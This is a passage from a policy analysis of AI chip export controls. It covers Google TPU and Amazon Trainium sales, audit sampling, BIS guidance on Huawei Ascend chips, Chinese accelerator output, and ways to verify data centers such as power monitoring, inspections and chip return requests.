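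It is unclear whether Amazon sells Trainium hardware in the same way. In December 2025 it announced AI Factories, an arrangement in which it installs and runs Trainium and Nvidia servers in a customer's own data center. A regulator should ask Amazon whether it has ever transferred ownership of a Trainium chip, because the new owner would control what happens to it.

### Keys, registers and reports after a sale

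When Google sells a TPU system, any secret key inside the hardware goes with it. Google would probably keep the register of matching public keys and the authority to sign new firmware, as Nvidia does for its GPUs. Google's public statements about the sales don't confirm this or make clear whether the systems contain the same security chips as its own servers. Commerce would need to ask about both before accepting location checks on sold TPUs.

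Google would know which chips it delivered, but only the buyer would know which rack each one was in or whether it had gone for repair. A complete register would need information from both.

| Arrangement | Keys and certificates | Current inventory | Who could sign the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google runs TPUs in its own building | Google | Google | Google |
| Oracle buys TPUs for its cloud | Probably Google | Oracle | Oracle |
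| Anthropic leases TPUs through Broadcom | Probably Google | The operator of the site | Depends on who controls the chips |
| A foreign company buys TPUs | Probably Google | The buyer | The buyer, if Commerce finds it reliable |
| Amazon runs Trainium in a customer's building | Amazon | Amazon | Amazon, if its control is secure enough |

The lease is the hardest case because there may be no single company with continuous control over the equipment's operation, repair and disposal. A lessor normally keeps ownership and takes the equipment back at the end, while the customer uses it and a third company may run the building. When the five-year lease ends, someone will also have to account for a large number of used TPUs.

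No single rule sets out who must report after a sale. The November rule puts the duty on whoever exports or transfers the chip. Huizenga's text lets Commerce demand information from companies along the supply chain, but it doesn't specify who must report routinely. It requires Commerce to seek public comment on which kinds of companies the reporting requirement should cover.

A sensible rule would require the seller to report serial numbers and the delivery address, and the owner to report its inventory every six months. Both would report any later resale. Google could also make location checks a condition of sale, as Nvidia now does for foreign neoclouds. Under the Act, these duties would apply only to chips abroad.

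When Google sells TPUs, a regulator gets a second set of records to compare with Google's, but diversion also becomes easier because the buyers can resell the chips.

### Auditing a list of 10,000 chips

An auditor doesn't have to inspect every chip on an inventory list. Suppose that the list has 10,000 chips and 100 of them, or 1%, are missing. The auditor picks 300 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips. Each one has a 99% chance of being there, so the chance that all 300 are there is:

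0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

The auditor therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. The exact figure is slightly higher because the auditor won't pick the same chip twice. On average, the check would find three missing chips.

Smaller losses are much harder to find:

| Missing out of 10,000 | Chance that a check of 300 finds at least one | Chips to check for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
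| 100 | 95% | About 300 |
| 10 | 26% | About 2,600 |
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 |

If all 300 chips are present, the auditor can be fairly confident that less than about 1% of the list is missing, but the sample doesn't prove the Act's statement that "all" chips are accounted for.

A sample of 300 would also detect a 1% loss from a list of a million chips, but 1% would then be 10,000 chips. That many TPUv7s would have as much computing power as about 23,000 H100s, enough for a large AI cluster. To have a 95% chance of detecting 100 missing chips out of a million, an auditor would have to check about 29,500. Commerce should therefore base the sample size on the number of missing chips it is willing to overlook rather than a fixed percentage.

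The calculation assumes that the list is complete and that the auditor can tell a listed chip from a substitute. If a company never listed 500 of its chips, no sample from the list can reveal them, and only an outside delivery count would help. A forged serial number sticker can also make a substitute look genuine. Sampling doesn't show where a missing chip went or who has been using the chips that are present.

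Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill's "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so a company could hide evidence before the auditor arrived. Rehman has no legal background, but Huizenga's text uses the same wording. A company with several data centers could also move chips between them from one visit to the next. The auditor should choose which serial numbers to check, reveal them only on arrival, and visit the sites close together in time.

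An out-of-date list can make an honest company look like a smuggler. If a data center replaced 45 of its 10,000 chips during the year and never updated the list, a check of 300 listed chips would have about a 75% chance of finding at least one missing. The company needs a chance to produce its repair and disposal records before BIS treats a missing chip as evidence of smuggling.

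## Dealing with Huawei Ascend and other Chinese accelerators

Commerce could require Google to account for every TPU it sends abroad. It has no comparable power over Huawei, which keeps its engineers, secret keys and firmware in China. BIS can still restrict the memory, tools and software used to make Ascend chips, and it can penalize companies that buy, use or service the finished chips.

### BIS's guidance of May 2025

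BIS aimed its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) at buyers and users. GP10, an older part of the export regulations, works somewhat like a law against handling stolen goods. Nobody may buy, sell, finance, store, transport, use or service a product if they know that someone has broken the export rules in connection with it.

BIS's argument for applying the prohibition to Ascend has four steps:

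1. A Chinese-designed accelerator powerful enough for category 3A090 is probably subject to US rules, because its designer used American software or its foundry used American equipment.
2. Sending the design files to the foundry probably required a US license, and so did sending the finished chips back. The involvement of certain companies on the Entity List, a BIS blacklist that includes Huawei, could also have required one.
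3. If nobody obtained those licenses, someone probably broke the rules while making the chip.
4. "Knowledge" of a violation includes being aware that one is highly probable, and BIS has now told the whole industry that it is.

The last step has a precedent. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, BIS published a list of aircraft that had apparently flown into Russia or Belarus in violation of US rules. Lichtenbaum (2025), in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use*, explains that the list gave every company in the industry the necessary knowledge, so anyone who serviced one of those aircraft risked a penalty. But outsiders can identify an aircraft when it lands at an airport, while an Ascend chip can stay in a closed building for as long as it is used.

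BIS named three chips, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, and said the list was incomplete. The newer Ascend 950 isn't on it, but it scores well above the main 3A090 threshold of 4,800. Chips from other Chinese designers can also fall under 3A090. The specifications Epoch AI has collected for Cambricon's main accelerator, the Siyuan 590, imply a score of about 4,100 to 5,500. Even at the low end, 3A090 would cover the chip unless its logic area exceeded about 2,500 square millimeters, roughly three times the largest single piece of silicon a foundry can make.

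The warning applies to people and companies "in the United States and abroad", and the possible penalties include prison, fines and loss of export privileges. BIS tells buyers to confirm with their supplier that the necessary licenses were obtained. It makes an exception for anyone who obtains a chip solely to analyze its technical capabilities. According to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*, the usual license exceptions don't help, and a company would need a separate waiver from BIS.

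BIS officials have since described an even broader reading to industry groups. Lichtenbaum, who formerly ran export administration at Commerce, reports that the officials would apply the prohibition to a company that supplies any part for another company to build into an Ascend server, or that updates software supporting the chip. He finds the legal basis unclear, because the parts supplier arguably isn't using or servicing the Ascend chip itself.

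The guidance prohibits "use" but doesn't explain whether a cloud customer who rents time on an Ascend chip, or sends a question to an AI model running on one, is using the chip. A company that wants to comply would have to ask BIS.

### Changed wording and enforcement

BIS said in its first press release that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" would violate US export controls. The Japan Times reported that BIS soon removed the phrase and referred instead to the "risks" of using the chips. China's Commerce Ministry had complained that the guidance violated the consensus the two countries had just reached at trade talks in Geneva, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2025).

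The revision changed the tone more than the law. The guidance itself still covers foreign companies, and it had only ever called a violation highly probable. An Ascend chip made with all the necessary US licenses would be legal to use, though there is little reason to think Huawei has them.

On May 21, 2025, a Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesperson then warned that anyone who helps carry out the US measures may be breaking China's anti-foreign sanctions law (Export Compliance Daily, *China Threatens Legal Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance*, 2025). A multinational with offices in both countries could therefore face a US penalty for using Ascend and a Chinese penalty for refusing to use it.

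BIS doesn't appear to have publicly penalized anyone for using an Ascend chip. Kharon, a risk research company, describes a surge of penalties over chip-related exports to China in early 2026, but almost every case involved shipments to SMIC, Huawei's foundry. The lack of public penalties for using Ascend doesn't prove that the guidance has failed, because investigations can take years and a company that decides against Ascend leaves no public case.

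BIS has been more forgiving about American chips. FDD (2026), a policy brief from a Washington research group, discusses newer guidance on selling them to Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China. BIS said these sales require a license but that firms could keep operating hardware they had already bought.

### A penalty that doesn't depend on the chip

BIS can enforce General Prohibition 10 without a signal from any chip, so enforcement doesn't require a protected key in the chip, a nearby landmark server or firmware from Huawei. An invoice, a shipping record or a cloud company's advertisement could show that a company bought or used Ascend hardware.

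For the same reason, the guidance doesn't produce a register of chips or show where they are. It may make them harder to find, because a company that fears a penalty has a reason to hide its Ascend servers.

The threat also works best on companies that need something from the United States. A Malaysian bank that holds dollars and buys Nvidia GPUs has much more to lose than a state-owned data center in Inner Mongolia whose operator already expects to use Chinese hardware.

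### How many chips Huawei makes

Huawei will produce about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, according to the median estimate in Epoch AI's study of the company's plans. The 2026 chips are equivalent to about 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will ship about 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, it reaches only 6%.

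The main limit is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another and placed next to the processor. Chinese companies make little of it so far. Epoch AI arrived at its total by asking how many Ascend chips each source of memory could support:

| Chip | Estimated output in 2026 | Likely memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that Chinese companies can supply |
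| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM |

About a third of the chips therefore depend on foreign HBM. Chinese companies stockpiled large amounts of it before US controls on HBM took effect in December 2024, but Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then has only Chinese HBM, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Controls on memory may limit the number of untracked Ascend chips more than any rule about the chips themselves.

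The origin of a chip's parts also matters for BIS's legal argument. Epoch AI cites a teardown of the 910C that found processor silicon from TSMC and memory from South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. BIS can more easily argue a violation in those cases than for a chip made entirely in China, where it has to rely on the foundry's American equipment or the designer's American software. If Huawei and SMIC ever replaced both, BIS would lose much of the basis for its argument.

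Other Chinese designers are also expanding. Cambricon is targeting 500,000 chips for 2026, including up to 300,000 of the Siyuan 590 and its successor, the 690, according to a Bloomberg report that Epoch AI cites. If all 300,000 were 590s, they would equal about 78,000 H100s, less than a tenth of Huawei's output. Biren, Baidu and Alibaba are increasing production, and all of them compete with Huawei for Chinese memory.

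### Where the chips run

Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centers. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate from satellite images and public documents that the campus has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Epoch AI's directory entry *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's capacity at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with Ascend 910B and 910C chips and 170 megawatts of power for computing equipment. Three buildings were operating by August 2026. A fourth should raise the total to about 104,000 H100-equivalents around the end of the year. A fifth, with Ascend 950 chips, should raise it to about 141,000 in early 2028.

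Epoch AI's yearly estimates imply that Huawei will have made about 1.6 million H100-equivalents from 2024 through 2026. Horinger has about 5% of them, and the rest could be in many places. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 1,000 data centers in China, run by over 60 companies, with a combined capacity of more than 24 gigawatts. That figure includes ordinary data centers as well as those for AI. Earlier published estimates of China's capacity differed by a factor of 15.

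Knowing the total wouldn't show who uses the chips either. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs customer verification or something similar to find out how China uses computing power. That could work for Chinese companies that rent from American clouds, but a US rule wouldn't make Huawei's cloud hand over its customer list.

One publicly known user is the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, which said in December 2026 that Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Serving live traffic is inference, which is easier to move to a new chip than training. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model on Ascend but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went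 back to Nvidia.

Training on Chinese chips may now be more practical. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether the claim is technically plausible. A government that assumed Ascend was useful only for inference could miss a large training run.

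### Sales and offers abroad

Malaysia is the best-documented case. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced that the country would deploy 3,000 Ascend chips, but her office withdrew the remarks the next day. By September 2026 the government was leaning toward Huawei's chips for a 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) project meant to give Malaysia more control over its national data. Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026), a Bloomberg story, describes strong opposition from the Trump administration. Stan (2026) notes in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* that the warning concerned the same accelerators Malaysia was considering.

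Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Huawei had offered small numbers of older Ascend 910B chips to potential customers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, but had not completed any of those deals by then.

Two weeks after the Malaysian report, Huawei paused its plans to sell AI chips worldwide because it couldn't meet demand in China, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). Large exports are therefore unlikely for now, though a few politically important projects could still go ahead. Huawei can also rent foreign customers time on chips in China without exporting them.

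### Would tracking send buyers to Huawei?

Critics of the Chip Security Act argue that requiring tracking on American accelerators could lead foreign buyers who distrust the US government to choose chips without it. The United States would then lose the sale and any chance of knowing where the buyer's chips are.

CSIS makes a similar argument, comparing accelerators with the F-35 fighter jet. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered or backed away from buying the F-35, partly because they worried about American control through its software. But a location check gives Washington far less power over a buyer than the F-35 does, because the jet depends on its maker for decades of parts and updates.

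The dispute over the H20, Nvidia's weaker chip for China, is the most direct example. In July 2025, China's cybersecurity regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks", citing claims from American experts that the chips could track a user's location or be disabled remotely. Nvidia denied this. Weeks earlier, the Trump administration had reversed its restriction on selling the H20 to China.

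The dispute shows that even a proposal to track chips can damage trust, since no law required tracking at the time. It is weaker evidence about how other countries would react, because Beijing also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that the government has told technology companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their overseas operations. Regulators also require Chinese customers who order H200s to use them only inside China, so the two rules together leave few places to use the chip. Nvidia now says it is "effectively foreclosed" from China's data center market. Removing the location check from the Act would probably not change that.

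Malaysia is a better test because it can buy from either side. Its interest in Huawei suggests that some governments will consider Chinese chips to gain more control over their data. But tracking is only one possible reason to choose them. American chips also require export licenses, and CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) explains that Washington tightened those rules for much of Southeast Asia in November 2026. A buyer who can't get a license has a much stronger reason to switch than one who must run a small location program.

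Tracking could even make American chips easier to buy. Huizenga's version of the Act would have Commerce recommend whether to relax export controls in some countries for chips with security mechanisms. If Malaysia could get Nvidia GPUs faster by accepting location checks, the requirement might increase Nvidia's sales there.

The main reply to the substitution argument is that Huawei has too few chips to sell. If it exported a tenth of its 2026 output, those chips would equal 88,000 H100s, or about 0.4% of what Nvidia will ship. Chinese chips also have weaker software, which Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable. The paper expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

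Some versions of this reply overstate the gap between Huawei and Nvidia, though it is very large. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* says that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 wouldn't bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output. That doesn't fit Epoch AI's newer figures, by which a hundred times Huawei's 2026 output would be 88 million H100-equivalents, nearly four times what Nvidia will ship this year.

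Limited supply also doesn't rule out individual deals. Epoch AI assumes an Ascend 950DT costs about $20,000. At that price, Malaysia's entire $494 million would buy fewer than 25,000 chips, or about 1.6% of Huawei's 2026 production. Huawei could supply that many if Beijing considered the project important enough. Tracking is therefore unlikely to cause a mass switch to Chinese chips soon, but it could contribute to the loss of a few national projects.

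The reply may weaken after 2028. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production. That would be less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to produce in 2028, but enough to supply many foreign buyers. If the Chip Security Act passes at the end of 2026, its stronger second round of requirements could arrive at about the same time.

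### The waiver for foreign competition

Huizenga's text anticipates this problem. Every year Commerce would have to assess how competitive foreign accelerators are with American ones. Commerce could also waive any of the Act's requirements after consulting the State, Defense and Energy Departments, but it would have to make three findings:

- Carrying out the requirement places an undue burden on US competitiveness.
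- It is inconsistent with US national security interests.
- Commerce's other export control powers have not adequately dealt with the problems caused by a "sufficient volume" of foreign chips that the Act doesn't cover.

Commerce would have to send Congress a detailed quantitative analysis at least 30 days before using the waiver, but it wouldn't need Congress's approval. The waiver also wouldn't depend on the result of the yearly assessment, so a report that Huawei was catching up would not trigger it by itself.

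"Sufficient volume" has no numerical definition. Suppose Commerce set it at 10% of new computing power in markets outside the United States and China, and that a quarter of Nvidia's 2026 output, about 5.8 million H100-equivalents, went to those markets. If Nvidia and Huawei were the only suppliers, Huawei would have to export about 640,000 H100-equivalents to reach 10%. That is nearly three-quarters of everything it makes and far more than it exports now.

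Commerce would have to link sales of foreign chips to the tracking requirement, not just count the chips. The best evidence would be contracts that American companies lost because the buyer objected to the tracking mechanism. Commerce should compare those cases with sales lost over price, delivery times or export licenses. Lobbying letters that predict lost sales would be much weaker evidence.

The third finding would be hard to make today. Commerce would have to show that its existing powers, which include enforcing the Ascend guidance, had been inadequate. If BIS has never penalized a foreign company for using an Ascend chip, Congress could reasonably ask why BIS wants to exempt American chips from tracking before it has tried enforcing that guidance.

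The finding concerns the volume of foreign chips "not covered by the requirements", but many Ascend chips are probably subject to US rules and could technically count as covered. A literal reader might therefore exclude them from the volume. Congress could fix this by referring to foreign chips that lack a working mechanism, whatever their legal status.

### Designers in Korea, Japan and Europe

Buyers could also avoid tracking by switching from American chips to ones designed in allied countries. CSIS expects companies in countries such as France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel to benefit if buyers see American chips as politically encumbered. South Korea's Rebellions and FuriosaAI and Japan's Preferred Networks also design accelerators. BIS's Ascend guidance doesn't apply to these allied companies, because it concerns designers based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo.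 The foreign direct product rule could still cover their chips on the way to China, but perhaps not an ordinary sale from Korea to France. These companies are small compared with Nvidia, and their governments generally cooperate with Washington on export controls. The simplest solution would be for those governments to adopt the same tracking requirement and technical standard as the US.

### Who could require a mechanism in an Ascend chip?

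Beijing could track Huawei's Ascend chips more easily than other governments could, because Huawei has to obey Chinese law and its researchers have already built a prototype with attestation. Beijing might want to know whether companies are using scarce chips as intended or secretly reselling them abroad.

The Chinese government already intervenes heavily in which chips companies use. It limits Nvidia hardware, and Reuters reported in November 2025 that it had told new data centers with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. An inventory or location check would help enforce such a rule.

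In May 2025, China's industry ministry published a plan to connect public computing centers across the country by 2028 and give their resources standard identifiers, so that users can find and share capacity. Beijing could use a register of these resources to see how much computing power each center offers, but not to prove where an individual chip was. Foreign governments would have no right to see the register.

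A country that imports Ascend chips could set its own conditions. Malaysia, for example, could require Huawei to provide a list of serial numbers and public keys. It could also run a landmark server near the data center and send auditors to count the chips. Malaysia would have the most leverage before signing the contract. Huawei might accept to win a prominent foreign customer, but it could also refuse, since demand in China is strong.

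Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export or transship powerful AI chips of American origin. In November 2026 it told data centers to comply with US chip rules, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). If that instruction included BIS's Ascend guidance, the government would struggle to build its sovereign AI project with Huawei's chips. A permit based on performance instead of origin would cover chips from Nvidia, Google and Huawei, and would be easier to defend as neutral.

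But the host country's interests might differ from Washington's. Malaysia might care most about whether Huawei could disable the chips or read the country's data. Washington would probably want to know whether companies it has blacklisted were using the chips.

A foreign government would need an agreement with Beijing to track chips inside China. Beijing would probably expect something similar in return, such as information about accelerators in American data centers. China objected to BIS's guidance partly because it considered the guidance discriminatory, so it would be unlikely to accept a requirement that applied only to Ascend.

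Even with an agreement, Washington wouldn't want to rely on keys that Huawei had installed, and Beijing would have the same doubts about Nvidia's. Each side could record the other's public keys before the chips entered service, but neither could be sure that the other had declared every chip, so they would need evidence from the data centers.

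## Checking a data center without the chip designer's help

Every accelerator uses electricity, gives off heat and exchanges data over cables. An inspector can measure all three without a key or firmware from the designer, and can also enter the building and count the machines. But nearly all of these checks need somebody's consent.

Two papers rate such checks. Avellar and Grunewald cover ten methods that BIS could introduce within about a year. They rate a method's effectiveness "high" if a state-backed buyer, a company hiding behind shell firms and a broker set up to resell chips would all find it hard to evade. "Medium" means a sophisticated opponent could get around it. These ratings are based on the authors' judgment, not on tests.

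Ansari rates the readiness of 20 mechanisms from published research. "Currently deployable" means a working system or prototype exists, and "near-term" means only engineering work remains. "Requires R&D" means nobody has a working prototype, and "speculative" means the mechanism is only a concept. Where sources disagree, Ansari uses the more cautious assessment.

| Check | Who must consent | What it can establish | Effectiveness (Avellar and Grunewald) | Readiness (Ansari) |
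|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Nobody | That a large data center exists | Not rated | Not rated separately |
| Power monitoring | The utility or operator | Scale, and possibly the kind of work | Not rated | Deployable for scale, near-term for identifying AI |
| Video checks | The operator | Presence and number of chips | Medium | Not rated separately |
| On-site inspection | The operator and usually the host government | Presence and number of chips | High | Deployable |
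| Return request | The chip's owner | Presence of a named chip | High | Not rated |
| Limits on network links | The operator | Whether groups of chips can train together efficiently | Not rated | Near-term outside the chip, speculative inside it |
| Guarantee processor | The owner, and probably the designer | Amount and kind of work | Not rated | Requires R&D |

### Heat and electricity

Satellites can find a data center by its cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that this works reliably above about 10 megawatts, enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s. A site that size can fit into 2,000 square meters, but it needs cooling towers or large chillers that would look odd on such a small building. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hotel or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. The 10-megawatt figure comes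 from a single image classifier, which found every data center above that size in its sample and missed the four below it.

The computing power that 10 megawatts can support depends on the chips. Huawei's Horinger campus needs about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, roughly twice what Koopmanschap and Barten assume for an H100, so 10 megawatts of its Ascend chips would provide about 4,800 H100-equivalents. More efficient chips make a site easier to hide because it draws less electricity for the same computing power. A site with older Ascend chips is therefore easier to spot than an H100 site with the same computing power.

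Even a site near the limit of satellite detection could do a lot of training. Ten thousand H100s running at 40% of their peak would reach the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days.

Electricity records can confirm a site's scale if the utility shares them. Data centers use a lot of power day and night, but so do smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 American cryptocurrency sites, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. High electricity use therefore justifies a closer look, but it doesn't prove that anyone is training AI.

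### Recognizing training from its power use

A faster meter can reveal signs of a large training run. During such a run, accelerators alternate about once a second between calculating, which uses a lot of power, and exchanging results, which uses less. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software that follows this cycle even when it speeds up or slows down. The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. In simulations where the operator wasn't hiding anything, the software detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1% of the recordings of a data center mainly running inference.

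A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a 1% false-alarm rate per period would still mean about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined a whole day's evidence. This caught 87% of runs that used the most effective disguise they tried, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per day. In small training experiments, that disguise also required about 80% to 90% more computation to reach the same result.

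These results are promising, but the power data was simulated. The researchers based their model of training power on published measurements, but they built the inference model without checking it against real data. Inference in large, regular batches could also look like training. TPUs and Ascend chips also exchange results during training, so their power use should have a similar rhythm, but its speed and strength could differ.

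Classifiers that learn from labeled examples may have more trouble with a new chip. Ansari, citing earlier work by Lennart Heim and colleagues, reports that classifiers identified AI training with 95% accuracy on data from the MIT Supercloud, a university computing cluster with Nvidia GPUs. The classifiers were tested on ten types of AI model and used power consumption, network traffic and measures of how busy the chips and their memory were.

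A classifier that is 95% accurate can still produce mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 jobs are hidden training and the classifier is right 95% of the time for both hidden training and legitimate jobs. It would flag nine or ten of the hidden jobs and about 50 legitimate ones.

The operator of the MIT cluster also wasn't trying to fool anyone, but more recent studies have tested operators who are. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reached 97% accuracy from the power draw of one Nvidia H200. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reached 98% across nine types of GPU. Detection fell as low as 48% in the first study and 43% in the second against some disguises that the classifiers hadn't been trained on. An additional test brought detection in the first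 study back to at least 98%. Rahman and Tajdari also used readings from the chip itself, so their method still depends on the designer's hardware and software.

A classifier can fail on a different setup even when nobody disguises the workload. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried two of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers on new recordings from an H200. One labeled all the recordings of an honest inference task as training, and the other completely missed the best-hidden training run. The measuring equipment differed between the studies, so the failures may not be due to the GPU. But if a classifier can fail on another H200, nobody should assume that it will work on a TPU or Ascend chip, which has different arithmetic units, memory and software.

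Kimpson's alternative is better suited to unfamiliar chips. The operator declares what its accelerators will do, and inspectors record the electric current while the chips do that work. A monitor later flags any current that looks different from those recordings. It doesn't have to learn what training looks like or use examples from another chip. In a test on one H200 with a small model, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of training that alternated with inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, most of which was idle time.

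Inspectors would have to supervise the initial recording, because if the operator secretly trained a model during it, the monitor could later miss hidden training without any sign of failure. The recording should also cover several days, because in one check a short recording from a single day led to false alarms on 29% of the same work on other days. The method is still unproven for a large data center that runs many kinds of work, whichever chips it uses.

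### Video checks

Avellar and Grunewald describe two ways to inspect a building remotely. In the first, fixed cameras send live video over a connection the auditor controls. Each camera holds a cryptographic certificate that proves which device the video came from, and another camera watches it for tampering. Nuclear inspectors already use sealed cameras in a similar way. In the second, an employee carries a camera through the building and follows the auditor's instructions.

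Both let an auditor confirm that machines are present and count them, but they reveal little about what the machines are computing. There is a serious risk that the live video is AI-generated. An auditor can make the video harder to fake by asking the employee, without warning, to hold up a code or open a particular rack. Laser scanners that detect movement around the equipment would add a second signal that a cheat would have to fake.

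The auditor needs to know what the chips should look like. This is easier to learn for Nvidia servers, which many companies buy, than for a TPU system that few people outside Google have seen. Google could supply photographs and serial numbers, or auditors could photograph the systems at the factory.

### On-site inspection and the Super Micro case

Before an on-site inspection, the operator submits its export license, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks, delivery records and the names of the staff who will meet the inspectors. The inspectors then check a random sample of chips and photograph what they find. Even without a reliable list, they can see if a building is too small for the number of chips its owner bought.

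Inspection is well established, but it is labor-intensive and shows only what is in the data center on the day of the visit. BIS has few resources for it. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using accredited private auditors, though no accreditation system exists yet.

The Super Micro case shows how an inspection can fail. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarizes the March 2026 indictment, which alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025, claiming they were for its own use. The company allegedly had many of them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China, including at least $510 million worth in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

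To hide this, the defendants allegedly set up thousands of nonworking dummy servers that looked like the real ones. Super Micro's auditors visited a warehouse with dummies in August 2025. Before a later visit by the Commerce Department, two men allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial number stickers onto the dummies and their boxes. According to Avellar and Grunewald, one defendant also posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection.

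Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor whom the indictment calls a "fixer", pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). AsiaOne dates the staging for the Commerce Department to December 2025. Super Micro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). The third defendant, Ruei-Tsang Chang, was a fugitive when the case was announced. Prosecutors didn't charge Super Micro itself.

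Inspectors could have exposed the dummies by choosing a few boxes at random, plugging in the servers and requesting a signed attestation from each GPU, which a non-working replica can't produce. A video call that only showed the serial numbers would probably have missed the fraud. Power monitoring and delay-based location checks wouldn't have helped much either, because genuine servers are also switched off while in a warehouse. Regulators could require owners to switch on a random sample of stored servers every few months.

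An inspector who didn't trust Huawei's attestation could have an Ascend server run a test calculation. Multiplying two tables of numbers, each with 100,000 rows and 100,000 columns, takes about 2 × 10^15 operations. An Ascend 910C could do that in about three seconds at its peak speed, while an ordinary processor would need minutes. The inspector would have to disconnect the network first so the server couldn't send the problem to another computer. The test would show that the hardware was powerful, but it wouldn't prove which chip the server contained.

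### Returning a named chip

Instead of visiting, BIS could choose a serial number at random and tell the owner to send that chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office within 24 to 48 hours. Staff there would check the chip and send it back, and BIS could lend the owner a replacement in the meantime. The sampling math is the same as for an audit.

Sending the requested GPU would have been difficult for the Super Micro conspirators, because they would have had to get it back from a customer in China. Staff would need to test the chip as well as read its label, since an owner could send a replica or move the serial number to another chip.

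Meeting the deadline doesn't by itself prove that a chip was in the right country. A flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours, so a smuggler could bring back a single chip in time. Recovering many chips from several Chinese buyers at short notice would be much harder. Avellar and Grunewald suggest requiring the use of an established delivery company, whose records would show where it collected the package.

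BIS would first need a central registry of chips and their owners, and it could make returning chips on request a condition of an export license. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high smuggling risk, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. Custom accelerators would take more work. For example, Google mounts several TPUs on one board, so an owner might have to remove the whole board, and embassy staff would need a way to test it. For Ascend chips, the importing country could include return requests in the purchase contract.

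### Sensors on network links

When many accelerators train one model, they have to exchange large amounts of data. If a model has 100 billion adjustable numbers and the chips exchange a two-byte correction for each after every step, that comes to 200 gigabytes per step. A link that carries one gigabyte a second would need 200 seconds to send this, although a training step normally takes about one second. Sending finished text requires far less data. Even 100,000 words a second would be less than one megabyte a second.

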